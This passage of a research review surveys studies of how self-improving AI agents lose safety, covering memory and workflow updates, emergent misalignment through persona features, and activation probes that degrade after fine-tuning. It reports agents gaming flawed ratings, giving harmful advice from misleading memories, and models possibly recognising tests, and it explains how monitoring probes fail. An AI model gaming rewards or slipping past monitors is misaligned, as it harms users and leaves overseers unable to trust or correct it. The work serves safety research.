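Shao and colleagues saw this decline in safety even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. But *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on harmless data also weakens safety. A useful control would be a model trained for the same number of steps on problems written by people. If it lost as much safety, there would be little reason to blame the problems the self-improving model wrote for itself or any concepts it formed while solving them.

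The results for memory and workflow were more dramatic:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

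The workflow result looks like a side effect of more search. After a 20-round search for a better way to solve programming problems, an optimiser produced a workflow that writes three answers and combines them into one. The combining step tended to favour detailed answers. In one case it favoured a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

If each of the three responses had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time (0.363³). A step that always chose an answer over a refusal would therefore reduce refusals slightly more than the table shows. Responses to the same request aren't independent, so selection may not explain the whole drop, but the agent needed no new concept to become less safe.

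The memory result is harder to interpret. The agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. It refused only about half of the harmful requests when its prompt included those summaries. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience, and telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules helped somewhat. Any long set of programming notes might also make a request for malware look like routine work. Giving the agent equally long notes from another source would test this.

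Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models memories of what had earned good feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models then chose an action that harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the memories. One medical agent advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so this part of the study shows how agents use misleading memories but not how often they create them.

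In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent did create one. Its safety was stable until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its performance on ten safety tests fell sharply. Like the courier, this agent exploited a flawed measure.

The tool experiment comes closest to a harmful change of terms. In each of 25 cases, an agent could make a tool during a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, 34.5% with a faulty tool and 31% with a sound tool that the agent used carelessly. The experiment had no comparison in which agents wrote fresh code for the second task, so we can't tell how many of the unsafe outcomes came from reuse.

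In another example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can also identify a patient. The agent had turned "personal information" into a primitive that worked for customers but missed part of what privacy required for patients. Deleting the tool and asking the agent to start again would show whether the stored definition caused the error. If the agent then removed the ages and postcodes, this would be a small case of harm caused by a change of terms.

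Shao and colleagues found that a short round of safety training after Absolute-Zero raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one-off repairs like this can't last, because the loop that caused the problem keeps running. This is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about how such loops work, and Shao and colleagues' result after a single repair doesn't test it.

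### An agent and its unchanging twin

Das and colleagues designed SEABench to separate the effects of self-modification from chance. Their agents are personal assistants with access to 89 files about a fictional person's life, including email, health and finances. In each of 48 sequences, an agent does five ordinary tasks and may update its instructions, its memory or its tools, depending on the sequence. Das and colleagues then freeze the agent and give it five safety tests, each of which has a safe solution. They give the same tests to a copy that never updated itself.

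They ran this with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The self-modified agents completed more of the test tasks than their twins in all but one combination of model and update type. They also had safety failures in every combination, while the twins had none.

The twins' perfect record is partly due to how the tests were selected. Das and colleagues kept only tests that the unmodified agent had passed, then reworded the tasks up to five times to find cases where the modified agent failed and its twin didn't. The benchmark therefore shows that such failures exist in current models, but not how common they are. Das and colleagues also relied on a language model to judge whether an earlier update caused each failure.

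Because both agents use the same model and take the same tests, this is better evidence that self-modification can cause harm than a before-and-after comparison would be. It is weaker evidence about whether self-modification introduces new terms. For example, an assistant may learn to combine every relevant record when preparing for a medical appointment, and then do the same when an employer asks a question. The assistant has applied the rule too broadly, but "relevant" might have had the same loose meaning all along. Removing one update at a time and repeating the tests would show which updates mattered. A researcher could then check whether those updates introduced new terms or only made the agent more likely to act.

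Das and colleagues also found that the modified agents' written reasoning differed from that of their twins. Monitoring this reasoning reduced unsafe behaviour with few false alarms, so at least one safeguard remained useful after self-modification.

### Narrow training and broad changes

Ordinary fine-tuning can change what a model appears to pursue. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and the models began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented nearly identical code as material for a security course. The models evidently responded to the intention behind the examples as well as to the code.

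*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) locates the features responsible for this effect. A persona is a character that a model can play, and a subspace here is a small set of directions in the model's internal activity. Four unrelated kinds of harmful training relied on the same subspace, which was present before fine-tuning. Removing activity in those directions during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without the harmful training raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. Blocking the directions in the weight updates instead made almost no difference.

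*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar results from four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and the assistant's identity. Adjusting a single feature could make an aligned model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

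A likely explanation is that training favors the changes that are easiest to learn. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona features as gateways. A model can fit the harmful examples faster by strengthening an existing "evil" feature than by learning a special rule for one kind of code, but that feature also affects its medical advice and political opinions.

These experiments give unusually good evidence about causes because they both remove and add the suspected feature. They are also evidence against the idea that a broad change of goals requires new concepts. The model already had a concept of a villain, and training made that concept more influential. Vetter and colleagues traced the features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the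 same material did. Perhaps a model has to be trained to answer as the character, rather than just on text about it.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model also becomes worse at keeping different characters apart. Losing those distinctions would be a change of representation. The study compares harmful with harmless fine-tuning, a sensible control because any further training might blur the characters. Even if collapse occurs, it may accompany the misaligned answers without causing them, since blocking the persona directions was enough to prevent those answers in the other experiment.

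*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a newer variant, in which training a model against its own beliefs can also cause misalignment. The idea grew out of evidence that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems strengthens a model's "evil" trait. If a faulty evaluator in a self-improvement process rewards answers that the system represents as false, the system might become misaligned as well as learn wrong answers.

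### Probes after further training

Developers can also use probes to check a model's internal activity for concepts such as harmfulness or honesty. A probe measures how far the activity points in a particular direction. If later training moves the concept to a different direction, a probe that hasn't been retrained may miss it.

Suppose a probe scores 0.95, meaning that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 95% of the time. Suppose also that training rotates the concept by an angle θ without weakening it, and that the other activity is normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. The frozen probe's score becomes

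Φ(1.645 × cos θ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Rotation | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 14° | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 45° | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 60° | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Retraining the probe is therefore a useful control. If the new probe works, the concept has moved. If it doesn't, the model may have lost the concept or stored it in a way that a simple probe can't read.

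Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran this test on two open models with four kinds of probe and twelve kinds of update. Some updates only stored the weights less precisely to save memory, and others fine-tuned the model. The less precise weights caused a large drop, of at least 0.05, in just 1.9% of comparisons. Fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. The damage also depended on the concept (these figures include both types of update):

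| What the probe detects | Median score before | Median change | Large drops | Scores below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Small changes in these scores can hide a practical problem. The high-stakes probe's score fell by only 0.014, but when Duan set the probe to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, the share of real high-stakes cases it caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

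Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss. Duan also realigned the new activity with the old without labelled examples, and in a smaller test this repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. Probes fitted to an old representation can therefore give wrong readings on a new one, but here the model usually kept the distinction and the repair was easy. These were also routine updates rather than self-modifications, and a probe's wrong reading of a concept doesn't mean that the model's goals have changed.

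*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested probes that detect whether a statement is true, using models fine-tuned to play 30 different personas. A new probe trained on each model pointed in nearly the same direction as the original probe, with a cosine of about 0.97 (about 14 degrees apart). This is good evidence that a model can change how it talks without much change in how it represents truth.

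*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that honest and dishonest conditions became easier to tell apart in all five models after training on wrong answers, with scores rising by 0.162 to 0.275. But the new probes might have detected traces of the fine-tuning. An equal amount of training on correct answers would help show whether the increase has anything to do with honesty.

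*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some probes presented as deception detectors are effectively trained to spot lies. A system could also deceive people with carefully chosen true statements, so even a probe that reliably detects false statements wouldn't establish that the system's goals are honest.

Other work looks for descriptions that survive a change of model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each input by its similarity to a set of reference examples instead of by the model's raw activity, much as you can find a house on a rotated map if you know its distance from several landmarks. When weights were stored less precisely, probes using a shared set of reference examples lost at most 0.4 points on average, on a 100-point scale. Ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points after one model learned to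 refuse more requests. Portable monitors give some support to the hope behind natural latents, that different models share recognisable concepts, but they don't show that the models value the same things.

### Letting agents edit their values

Most self-improving agents aren't allowed to rewrite the tests they have to pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests, for example, were outside the code it could edit. The prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) instructs the agent not to modify tests or evaluation software, though an instruction is weaker protection than blocking write access. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that if a system revises the procedure that selects its successors, any guarantee about the old procedure needs to be checked again.

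One experiment, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), did let agents edit their stated values. It compared coding agents with fixed values, such as "openness" or "conservation", with agents that could revise theirs after each round, using ten runs of each version. The gap between the best and worst groups' average programming scores was three times as large with fixed values as with revisable ones. When agents could revise their values, the openness group lost its advantage and the conservation group improved.

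The fixed-value agents are the right control for the effect of editing, and the result suggests that starting values have less influence once agents can change them. But programming scores don't measure whether an agent still acts on a value, or whether "openness" has come to mean something else. To test for a change of meaning, researchers could show the original and revised agents the same new situations and ask which actions count as open. They could then check separately whether the agents choose those actions.

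*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: models kept the main words describing their values through long series of self-edits. This is evidence against the idea that self-modification quickly erases stated goals, but a word can survive after its meaning or influence has gone. The edits may also have done very little, which would make this a weak test of whether values survive. In a 101-round GPT-4o run, a blinded judge couldn't distinguish the edited version from its predecessor at any of 20 sampled steps. The judge rated GPT-5.1's edited versions worse more often than better.

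### What current assessments can detect

Published assessments of leading commercial models provide less evidence about the models' internal concepts than these experiments provide for small open models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. The company judges that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but acknowledges that some forms that appear only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

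In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Such a review can check the company's reasoning, but it has little chance of finding a shift in a model's concepts that the company has missed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to the company's feedback.

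In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk and questioned whether the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The models might have recognised that they were being tested, and the assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour. METR thought similar misbehaviour might also have gone undetected.

Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as part of its evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. This is reasonable if the new models resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. But Anthropic lists among the limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and past experience could be a particularly poor guide to a model that had changed how it represents concepts.

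To look for such a change directly, an assessor would need access to both versions of a model, labelled examples of the relevant concepts, and probes retrained on the new version. The retrained probes would show whether the model still represents harm or honesty. Checking whether it acts on those concepts would require behavioural tests, which can miss changes that appear only in particular settings. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless data made misaligned models look normal on general tests, although they still misbehaved on prompts resembling the original harmful training data. Assessors should therefore also test a self-improving agent on tasks like the ones on which it modified itself.
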